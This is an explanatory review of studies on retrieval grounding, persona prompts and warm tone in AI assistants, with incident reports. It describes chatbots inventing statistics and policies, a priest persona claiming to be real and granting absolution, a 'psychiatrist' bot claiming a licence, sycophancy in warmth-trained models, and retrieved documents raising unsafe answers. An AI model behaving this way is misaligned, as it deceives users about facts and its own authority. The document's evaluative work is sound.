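In an early study by Shuster and colleagues, researchers from their lab judged replies on topics that were absent from the training conversations. Of the replies from BART-Large, a small language model by later standards, 68.2% contained a false statement. When the model was given passages from Wikipedia, the rate was between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on how it combined them. Increasing the number of passages from five to 25 raised the best version's rate from 7.9% to 19.8%.

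BART-Large stored so little knowledge that almost any relevant passage improved its responses. Better models make fewer errors for grounding to correct, although WikiChat still raised GPT-4's support rate from 66% to 97%.

Commercial products have shown more modest gains. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools whose makers had promoted retrieval as a way to stop them from inventing law. The researchers registered just over 200 questions in advance so that they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. Legal experts read every answer and counted it as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main points.

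| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, ignoring incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 without documents hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools. However, it also answered more questions than the Westlaw and Practical Law tools, and when those tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Much of their advantage therefore came from answering fewer questions. GPT-4's instructions not to hedge unless absolutely necessary may have widened the gap. The tools may also use different underlying models, so grounding may not explain the whole difference. All of them have had time to improve since 2024.

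*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, September 2026) isolates the effect of the documents much better. It tested five open models on 1,000 harmless questions and supplied the documents directly, so search quality could not affect the results. Without documents, the models answered 4% to 10% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 92% with a document that contained the answer, but was only 20% to 33% when the answer was harder to find among distracting passages.

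The improvement is so large partly because the models, which are small at 7 to 14 billion parameters, could hardly answer these questions from memory. The test shows that grounding can help enormously when the store holds information the model lacks, but that much of the benefit disappears if the right passage is supplied along with many others.

Larger models also add claims that aren't in the documents they receive. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.9%. The related paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), focuses on summaries, where the model has all the evidence it needs. Newer models may do better. Developers comparing them should look for a separate grounding score. The main score in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, averages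 a grounding test with tests of memory, web search and answering questions about images.

### When the evidence is relevant but incomplete

Suppose a patient asks Ada whether the clinic can vaccinate her at six on Tuesday evening. The software finds a relevant leaflet, but it gives the vaccination days and not the hours, so it doesn't answer the question.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. Checking this requires only the question and the text, not the correct answer, so an assistant can run the check before it replies. When Gemini 1.5 Pro ran the check on 115 difficult examples, its labels matched human labels on 93% of them.

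Retrieval made the models more accurate overall but less likely to decline questions. The share of questions declined fell from 100% without documents to 18.6% with them for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that any text on the subject may make a model more confident, whether or not it contains the answer. A leaflet about vaccination days could therefore make Ada more likely to guess the hours.

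A model that declined whenever the text was insufficient would avoid these guesses, but it would also withhold many correct answers. The leading models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers came from what the models had learned in training, some relied on the passage for one missing fact, and others were lucky guesses. The answers are still unsupported, so a clinic's assistant should not give them.

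Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency check with the model's estimate of its confidence, and let it decline to answer when the two together predicted an error. Among the questions the models still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2% to 10%. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

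### Where the remaining errors come from

An answer needs to pass through three stages. The store has to contain the evidence, the search has to find it and the model has to use it faithfully. If these succeed 90%, 90% and 95% of the time, the share of questions with a supported answer is

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the store lacks the evidence for 10, the search misses it for another 9, and the model misuses it for about 4 more. Each failure rate would be reasonably good by itself, but together they affect about 23 questions, for which the user may receive a refusal or an unsupported answer.

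In the next table, the assistant declines some of the 19 questions for which it has no evidence. It answers all of the other 81, including the 4 where it misuses the evidence it found.

| Share of the 19 that it declines | Supported answers | Refusals | Unsupported answers | Supported share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 0 | 23 | 77% |
| 20% | 77 | 4 | 19 | 80% |
| 50% | 77 | 10 | 14 | 85% |
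| 80% | 77 | 15 | 8 | 91% |
| All | 77 | 19 | 4 | 95% |

The counts are rounded. With the same store, search and model, an assistant can give unsupported answers to 23% of questions or to 4%, depending only on how readily it declines to answer. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without a refusal rate, as with the legal tools.

In this example, a model that never misused its evidence would raise the number of supported answers only from 77 to 81. Either a perfect search or a complete store alone would raise it to about 86. Developers whose leaflets have gaps would therefore gain more from filling them than from switching to a better model.

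Questions that need several passages are harder to answer. If an answer requires two passages and the search finds each 90% of the time independently, the second stage succeeds only 81% of the time and the overall success rate falls to 69%. The stages are also not independent in real systems, since an unusual question is more likely both to have no answer in the store and to confuse the search.

### Stores that are wrong, outdated or one-sided

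The calculation counts answers that the stored documents support, but those documents can be wrong. If 5% of the 77 supported answers repeat a mistake from the documents, only 73 are true.

Some errors arise while people or software prepare the documents. Automatic transcription garbled many of McCray's handwritten papers, and the transcript of one printed page contained only two words. Aydin and colleagues tried newer AI models, which produced fluent transcripts but were less reliable on the names of people, places and organisations. The team cleaned up the old transcripts instead, because it preferred losing information to inventing it. A garbled name usually makes a passage hard to find, but a plausible wrong name can result in a speech being credited to the wrong person.

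The Van Gogh memories carry a similar risk. The language model that prepared them dated 14 events outside the painter's lifetime, and the researchers corrected these. A wrong date within his lifetime would have been much harder to notice. The model also added drama, turning the plain statement that Theo urged his brother to paint more slowly into a speech in which Vincent asks how he can "deny the fervor that fuels my existence". If the persona later repeats this line, the answer will match the stored memory, although Van Gogh may never have said or thought anything like it. Keeping the original passage beside each memory would let a checker compare the answer with the biography instead.

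Other documents were correct when written but are now out of date. In the study by Shuster and colleagues, a model generated a response naming the footballer Thierry Henry as the current manager of Monaco. That was true when the researchers copied Wikipedia but not when they published. In law, a document can remain authentic after the rule in it has lapsed. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from a Californian case, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. Dates on passages help with facts such as who manages a team, but a legal assistant also needs a record of which decisions replaced which.

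Accurate sources can also be one-sided or too narrow. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, and Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to this limit. A persona based on someone's letters will tend to give that person's side of any quarrel.

Careful editing can further narrow the range of views an assistant presents. For Lighthouse, three history students independently answered whether McCray had needed to organise the Progressive Democratic Party, which campaigned for Black political participation. One student's short answer was "Not necessary, but effective." The combined short answer called the party essential and omitted this disagreement. An assistant restricted to approved answers would then present a debated judgement as settled.

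One clear advantage of a store over model memory is that fixing a mistake in a single leaflet can correct every later answer that relies on that leaflet. Until somebody notices the mistake and fixes it, the assistant gives the same wrong information to everyone who asks.

### Grounding and harmful requests

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that most of the 11 models they tested gave unsafe answers more often when they had trusted documents to answer from. They asked 5,592 harmful questions with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave unsafe answers in either condition.

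Harmful documents explain only part of the increase, since 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. With these safe sets, Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over fully to summarising sources.

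Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes by asking models 346 harmful questions whose answers are on Wikipedia. The table shows how often each model gave the correct, and therefore potentially dangerous, answer.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
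| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Having the answer in the documents made by far the largest difference. Documents on the same topic without the answer had mixed effects. Automatic judges rated Qwen's replies more harmful with such documents than with none, and Phi's slightly more harmful, while the other three models did about the same or better. So the finding that safe documents can cause unsafe answers holds for some models but not all. The low figures for unrelated documents are not necessarily reassuring, since a model may decline only because it can't find the answer, rather than because the request is dangerous.

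Neither study gave the models a persona, but both are relevant to anyone who builds one on a large archive. A soldier's papers may explain how to make explosives, and a medical archive may list dangerous doses for good reason. Developers who have tested a model's refusals without the archive should test them again with it.

### No experiment varies persona and grounding together

No published experiment appears to vary persona and grounding together. Such an experiment would need four versions of one assistant: plain and in character, each with and without the store. The Van Gogh study and RoleFact's tests without retrieved text removed the evidence but kept the model in character, so they lack the two plain versions. *HACK* (2025) uses persona prompts as one of several ways to induce hallucinations, but it studies what models already know, not documents they receive.

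*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) used a simulation in which one model taught another. The learners were on average 10.5% less accurate when the teacher retrieved the learner's personal history. However, the retrieved text described the user, and the teacher played no character. The result is a reason for caution about retrieving irrelevant personal material, but it doesn't show how a persona behaves with good evidence.

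The missing versions matter because the benefit of grounding may depend on the persona. The invented figures below illustrate this with the share of claims about the world that are unsupported in each of the four versions.

| Version | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 30% | 10% |
| Ada, the experienced nurse | 36% | 20% |

Grounding would lower the plain assistant's error rate by 20 percentage points but Ada's by only 16. With the store, Ada would make twice as many unsupported claims as the plain assistant. A study of Ada alone would show a large improvement but not this gap, and a study of the plain assistant alone would lead a clinic to expect a 10% error rate that its nurse persona could not achieve.

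A fair experiment would give both assistants the same model, questions and retrieved passages, and count claims about Ada's own life separately. It would also record the length of the replies, since a talkative persona makes more claims. Some questions should have no answer in the store, because an assistant playing an expert may be less likely to say "I don't know".

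## Unsupported details that a persona adds

Suppose a patient asks Ada, an assistant with a nurse persona, whether the flu vaccine is worth having. An assistant without a persona might answer that it lowers the risk of serious illness. Ada might add that it prevents 43% of hospital admissions, that a study at a London teaching hospital confirmed this, and that she saw the difference on her own ward. The patient asked for none of these details, and all of them are invented. Nurses talk about figures, hospitals and their own patients, so a model that imitates a nurse is likely to do the same, whether or not it has the facts.

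Each detail that a persona adds to an answer may lack support. If each detail independently has a 2% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five details has about a 10% chance of containing at least one unsupported detail, and an answer with 12 has about a 22% chance. A persona can therefore make an answer less reliable even if the error rate per detail stays the same.

### The same requests with and without a role

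In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what a role adds when the model has no documents to answer from. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests in which a user had assigned the model a role and a real task, then prepared each request with and without the role. One pair asks for code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, and the versions differ only in the words "as a data scientist".

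Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs of prompts, one version with a role and one without. Another model played the user and continued most conversations for five turns. A model judge wrote short lists of yes-or-no questions from the version without the role, then used them to score the answers to both versions.

One score, non-fabrication, covered concrete details such as statistics, studies, quotations, web addresses and named institutions. An answer lost marks for asserting such a detail without support in the conversation, whether or not the detail was true. The study used no retrieval and did not look anything up, so even a correct statistic from model memory counted as a failure.

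The researchers also added one to three simple rules to both versions, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase, and a program checked whether the model had followed all of them. The first two columns of the table show the change when the role was present, in percentage points of the scoring scale, so one point is 0.05 on a scale that runs up to 5.

| Model | Expert depth | Non-fabrication | All rules obeyed, without and with the role |
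|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.81 | −2.45 | 76.9% / 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.45 | −1.60 | 80.3% / 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.61 | +0.05 | 80.3% / 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.27 | −0.67 | 84.5% / 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.70 | +0.91 | 78.4% / 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.22 | −0.95 | 74.9% / 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.54 | −1.59 | 89.4% / 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.02 | −0.84 | 89.0% / 58.9% |

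Expert depth rose clearly in six of the eight models and hardly changed in Claude and Llama. In the sepsis request, for example, the model described a generic prediction program when it had no role. When given the role of a data scientist, it chose a method suited to rare events and warned that giving a lot of fluid, which is standard for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

A warning like that could be the most useful sentence in the answer, but it came from the model's memory. If Ada's leaflets didn't mention it, a rule that allows only supported claims would delete it, along with much of the depth that makes an expert persona attractive. A clinic that wants both that depth and supported claims has to put expert material in the store.

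### A small average cost that depends on length

The average change in non-fabrication was small, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. But in side-by-side comparisons, which covered six of the eight models, the judge preferred the version with the role on this measure only 22% to 36% of the time, depending on the model. A side-by-side choice registers even slight differences that barely change the average.

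Three other judges from different companies rescored 200 pairs and also found a decline of 0.05 to 0.20 points on the five-point scale. Human annotators agreed only moderately with the main judge about which details had support, so Ji and colleagues rely on the direction of the effect, not its size.

The decline disappeared when the researchers allowed for length. Answers with a role tend to be longer, especially from the Qwen models. Among Qwen pairs of similar length, the role version scored 0.05 higher for non-fabrication, and a statistical adjustment for length left a difference of −0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence against the idea that a role makes a model generally more prone to invent things. Users still receive the longer answer, however, with any unsupported details it contains. The researchers argue that length is part of how the role has its effect,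 since the role makes the answers longer.

The researchers took 321 failures by the largest Qwen model when it had a role and sorted them by the kind of detail involved. Unsupported statistics made up 32.7%, and named people, organisations or institutions made up 25.2%. The rest included technical resources, studies and web addresses. These failures affected 7.3% of the model's answers in a role. The researchers did not sort the failures the model made without a role, so we can't tell from these figures which kinds the role made more common.

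In an extreme case, a user asked for a long, professional case study of a patient, with references to images. The plain version refused because the images did not exist. As a "Medical Researcher", the model gave precise measurements from scans and later added a journal article by "Smith" and "Doe" and an approval signature from a "Dr. A. Vance" at "St. Jude's Medical Center". The expert depth score rose from 1 to 5, and the non-fabrication score fell from 5 to 2.6. However, the request could hardly be met without inventing details, and the refusal scored 5 for non-fabrication because it contained nothing to check.

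These results largely leave out invented personal experience, because the non-fabrication score mainly covers details such as studies, figures and names. Another score measures whether the answer reflects the perspective and experience of the role. A claim such as "I saw the difference on my own ward" could therefore raise Ada's score for playing a nurse without lowering her non-fabrication score.

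### Details that stay in the conversation

Ji and colleagues also scored the four Qwen models after each turn, judging the whole conversation up to that point. Non-fabrication scores fell most between the first and second turns, by 7.1 to 8.3 percentage points, and had not recovered by the fifth. Conversations with a role scored lower at every turn than those without.

Some of this decline comes from the method. Scores are cumulative, so an unsupported statistic in the first answer still counts against the model in the fifth turn, and a longer conversation gives the judge more to object to. The simulated user also responded to what each version had written, so after the first turn the two conversations differed in more than the role. Still, a cumulative score is closer to what a patient experiences than a separate score for each answer, because a figure that Ada invents in her first answer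 stays on the screen and her later answers may build on it.

### Ignored instructions

All eight models followed the simple rules 17 to 30 percentage points less often when they had a role. This result doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and adjusting for length barely changed it.

One user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a "13th-month salary" in German text and banned commas from the response. Without a persona, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and a note, which contained commas, and pointed out that the pattern itself had none, as instructed. Compliance fell most for rules about the body of the answer, such as required words, forbidden words and length, and less for rules about its outer form, such as having a title.

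The models obeyed all the rules in 75% to 89% of cases without a role, but in 52% to 60% with one. It would be surprising for such different models to score so close together by chance. Some rules may fail almost whenever a role is present, or rewriting the requests may have introduced a difference besides the role.

The instruction "Use only the documents below" is also a rule about the body of the answer. The study did not test it, so the 17% to 30% increase in violations may not apply. But a developer who has tested such an instruction on a plain assistant has good reason to test it again after adding a persona. The same is true of an instruction to keep answers short, which would otherwise be the obvious way to limit unsupported details.

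### Whether an expert role improves accuracy

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas made a model's factual answers less accurate. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

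The personas did improve scores on a test of open-ended answers, for tasks including writing, role-play and extracting information. A "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of manipulative requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. Long persona descriptions helped most with these tasks but also harmed factual recall the most. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling what it learned in training.

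Their remedy, PRISM, trains a model to use what it learned from expert personas only for the kinds of request where those personas help. An assistant like Ada can't drop its persona whenever a patient asks a factual question, but the software can gather and check the facts without the persona and add its voice afterwards, much as WikiChat leaves style until last.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no change in accuracy. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions under four conditions, and another model rated the answers out of 5 with the condition hidden. In the best of the role conditions, software shortlisted suitable roles from a set of 38 and a model picked one for each question.

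| Rating out of 5 | No role | General expert | Role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |

Answers written in a role chosen for the question scored slightly better overall than answers with no role when people wanted advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain. They scored worse when people wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. Answers with a chosen role were also longer and had more caveats and specialist terms. A single model rated accuracy, so an invented statistic stated confidently could have gone unnoticed.

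*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from tests of nine open models on 27 tasks with known answers. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Irrelevant details did more harm. In the worst case, adding a name or a favourite colour to the prompt lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points. That figure is for the most damaging name or colour, so a typical one does less harm, but persona-based assistants nearly always have a name and often a list of likes and dislikes. Developers can compare a few names before choosing one.

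In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues conclude that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. Ji and colleagues cite it among several studies in which personas had small or unpredictable effects on test scores. In Ji and colleagues' own study, two judges thought the role had slightly improved the accuracy of subject-specific claims, and two thought it had reduced it.

None of these studies shows that an expert role reliably makes a model more accurate, and the results differ on whether it does harm. Hu and colleagues found lower accuracy in every subject area of MMLU, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues found mostly neutral or positive effects. Persona length may explain part of the difference, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues used prompts as short as "You are an expert in biology", but even the minimal personas that Hu and colleagues tested reduced accuracy to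 some extent. The two groups also used different questions and only partly similar models.

All of these studies tested models without a store of documents. If a role mainly interferes with recall, it may do less harm when the answer is already in the prompt. The improvement in extracting information, where the model works from text it has been given, is some evidence for this, but a model can still extract the right fact from a leaflet and then add an invented one to sound like a nurse.

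### A priest who claimed to be real

A persona can also make claims about itself that none of the expert roles in these tests required. In April 2024, the American organisation Catholic Answers released an app in which "Father Justin", an animated priest, answered questions about Catholicism. The organisation's IT director, Chris Costello, was confident that users would "not mistake the AI for a human being".

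Gina Christian of OSV News, a Catholic news agency, asked Father Justin whether he could forgive sins. He replied that "as a Catholic priest" he had the authority to do so. When she asked him to hear a confession, he said he couldn't do it through this medium. Al-Sibai reports in *Catholic Group Defrocks AI Priest After It Gave Strange Answers* that he claimed to be a real priest who lived in Assisi and had felt called to the priesthood "from a young age".

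A journalist from the Catholic news site The Pillar got further and received absolution and a penance, according to the Church Times. A writer for The Lamp, a Catholic magazine, found that in ordinary conversation the character said he could not perform sacraments, but that he gave the standard words of absolution to other people who simply asked. The app's restriction therefore failed only in some conversations, and a few friendly tests before the launch could easily have missed the failures.

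Catholic Answers removed the title within about a day and replaced the priest's clothes with an ordinary shirt. Its president, Christopher Check, declined to say Justin had been laicised "because he never was a real priest!"

Costello said that the answers drew on Catholic tradition and teaching. Checking them against those sources could have caught some of the app's mistakes. For instance, one user reported that Father Justin had approved of baptising someone with Gatorade, but Catholic teaching requires water. Checking would have helped much less with the absolution, because Catholic documents contain the words that priests use. A character who recites those words can match a reliable source exactly and still mislead because he isn't a priest, just as a chatbot can when it repeats a doctor's personal remarks.

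### A support agent who invented a policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them contacted customer support and received an email from "Sam". Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. In the email, which eWeek quotes, Sam described one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

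The company had no such policy, and Sam was a chatbot. After reports that customers were cancelling their subscriptions, co-founder Michael Truell apologised for the "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

The invented policy was a claim about the company, and a check against Cursor's own documents should have stopped it. Neither report describes which documents the chatbot had or shows that its persona caused the mistake, and a nameless chatbot might have invented the same rule. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot and said that people hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human". Checking the email's sentences would not have resolved that complaint, because a checker wouldn't normally treat a name at the end of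 an email as a claim. Even if the explanation had been correct, Sam's name could still have led customers to believe that a person had looked into their problem.

### Personas that claim a licence

A persona's false claims about itself are most serious when they concern a professional licence. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a conversation between a state investigator and "Emilie", a character on Character.AI, where users create chatbots for others to talk to. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

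The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the complaint, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether she could assess his need for medication, she replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." She also said she had studied at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years, and held licences in Britain and Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania licence number she gave was not valid. By mid-April 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

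The public description contains only the word "Doctor" and a field of medicine. If the model had no other information, it added the university, the years of practice and the licence itself in response to the investigator's questions. A real psychiatrist could answer such questions, so a model that stays in character will tend to answer them too.

Checking that a licence number exists isn't enough, because the number may belong to somebody else. When the television station WNEP ran its own test, the chatbot gave the number of an actual doctor, according to the station's report in a press round-up by the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. A search of the state's register would find that number under that doctor's name.

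Pennsylvania filed its complaint on 1 May 2026 under the state's Medical Practice Act, which makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or offer to, without a licence. The state asked the court to order the company to stop, and the act does not require it to show that anyone was harmed. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the case centres on the title "psychiatrist", the claim to a licence and the false licence number. On that theory, the quality of the medical advice hardly matters, because Emilie could have cited a sound source for every statement about depression and still have posed as a doctor.

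Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it was seeking a buyer and would wind the platform down if it found no suitable bid. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general set out the conditions they want any buyer to meet. These include removing characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their notice reserves the states' right to object to a sale but does not impose any conditions.

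Some states have gone further and restricted the therapist role itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A developer of a therapist persona therefore has to check the law before working on how well the persona's answers are grounded.

### Why claims about the self escape the check

Strictly requiring every claim to have support in the store would catch many of the errors in these cases. The table assumes a store of ordinary reference documents and a checker that makes no mistakes.

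| Statement or signal | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| Ada: the vaccine prevents 43% of hospital admissions | Rejects it, because no leaflet gives the figure |
| Sam: one device per subscription | Rejects it, because no policy says so |
| Father Justin: Gatorade will do for a baptism | Rejects it, because Catholic teaching requires water |
| Father Justin: the words of absolution | May accept them as an accurate quotation |
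| Emilie: I am licensed in Pennsylvania | Rejects it, unless claims about the character are exempt |
| Emilie: I am a doctor | The same, but accepts it if her description is in the store |
| The name "Sam" on an email | Nothing, because it isn't a sentence to check |

Developers have a reason to exempt what a character says about itself, since a strict rule would delete Ada's harmless remarks as well as her claim to a nursing career. But an exemption also lets through claims to a career or a licence, just as putting the character's life story in the store does.

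A better arrangement is to keep a short list of true facts about the software, separate from both the reference documents and the character's profile. Ada's list might include the facts that she is a computer program, has no licence, has never treated a patient and can't book appointments. The checker would compare any first-person claim about qualifications, experience or abilities with this list, but ignore her opinion of needles. It would also need to detect actions performed in words, such as granting absolution or offering a psychiatric assessment, because these imply an authority that the software doesn't have.

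Checkers don't review a persona's name, title, photograph or uniform, so developers have to choose these before the first conversation. If the clinic shows Ada in a nurse's uniform, every answer will imply a qualification she doesn't have, even when each sentence comes from a leaflet.

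## How warm or confident tone affects accuracy

Developers often give an assistant a tone without giving it a profession. They might ask Ada to be kind to patients or to sound sure of herself. Such instructions are meant to change only how the model phrases an answer, but models trained to sound warm have given more wrong answers. Researchers disagree about how much of the increase in errors comes from the tone itself.

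### Five models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral Small and a Qwen model to give warmer answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people, adding empathy, informality and validating language while keeping the content the same. The trained models still presented themselves as AI assistants, so the experiment tests tone rather than a character.

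The original and warm versions then answered questions from four sets: general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (part of the MASK benchmark) and medicine (MedQA). GPT-4o marked the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the set. The warm versions made 8.6 percentage points more errors on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for model and question set, the researchers estimated an average increase of 7.43 points.

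Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks from the user to the questions. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to about 5 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy, which Ibrahim and colleagues define as affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct.

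The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so their errors don't simply reflect a loss of capability. The exception was the smallest model, Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Length doesn't explain the errors either. Expert roles make answers longer, which leaves more room for unsupported details, but the warm replies were shorter than the originals, and errors still rose by 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

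The researchers left refusals out of most of the scores, but refusals matter to a clinic that wants its assistant to decline when the leaflets don't answer the question. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports 633 refusals of medical questions by the original Llama 70B and 50 by the warm one. Llama 8B showed a similar drop, from 708 to 56. The other three models changed much less.

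### From an average of 7 points to "10 to 30"

The abstract of the 2026 paper reports an increase in errors of "+10 to +30 percentage points", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. A selection from the earlier version's table, which has results for each model in 18 conditions, explains most of the difference. The figures are the extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points.

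| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

The abstract's range describes the worse cases. The increase reached 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, and Mistral Small and Qwen account for 28 of those. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o.

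The average for sadness also combines opposite effects. Sadness widened the gap for Qwen and the two Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral Small, so warm models don't always do worst with unhappy users.

The warm models made 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief, but in the same analysis they also made 7.6 points more errors when the user stated no belief. The false belief therefore added about 3.4 points, so the 11-point figure overstates the extra sycophancy.

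In Oxford's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". This wording doesn't make clear whether the figure is a percentage or percentage points. In the worst case in the table, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 points, or 36% in relative terms. The average drop of about 7 points is a better starting estimate for someone choosing an assistant's tone, though it varies a lot between models.

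### The tone or the training

A warm model differs from the original in both its tone and its extra training on old conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to separate the two by training three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions of Qwen and GPT-4o were about as accurate as the originals, and the cold version of Llama 70B was more accurate. Across all conditions, the change in the cold models' error rates ranged from an increase of 3 percentage points to a decrease of 13.

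The researchers also tested asking for warmth in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) instead of training the models to be warm. This had weaker and less consistent effects than training. On plain questions in the 2025 results, a warm prompt made Qwen 4.1 points less accurate but Llama 70B 4.4 points more accurate. When the user stated a false belief, Qwen's accuracy fell 9.3 points and Llama 70B's hardly changed.

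In the main reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue that much of the damage comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, in one version with the original replies and in another with warm replies. They also made 4,803 examples that matched the tasks in their tests, again with warm replies.

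Three of their question sets (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA) also appear in the earlier study. The table shows the average change in accuracy across these three, in percentage points.

| Model | Old conversations, tone unchanged | Old conversations, warm | Task-matched examples, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |
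| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 | −0.6 |

Training without any change of tone did as much harm as warm training, and matching the training examples to the tasks removed nearly all of the harm. Part of that improvement may come from practice, because the researchers took the matched examples from the training portions of their datasets and also used several of those datasets as tests.

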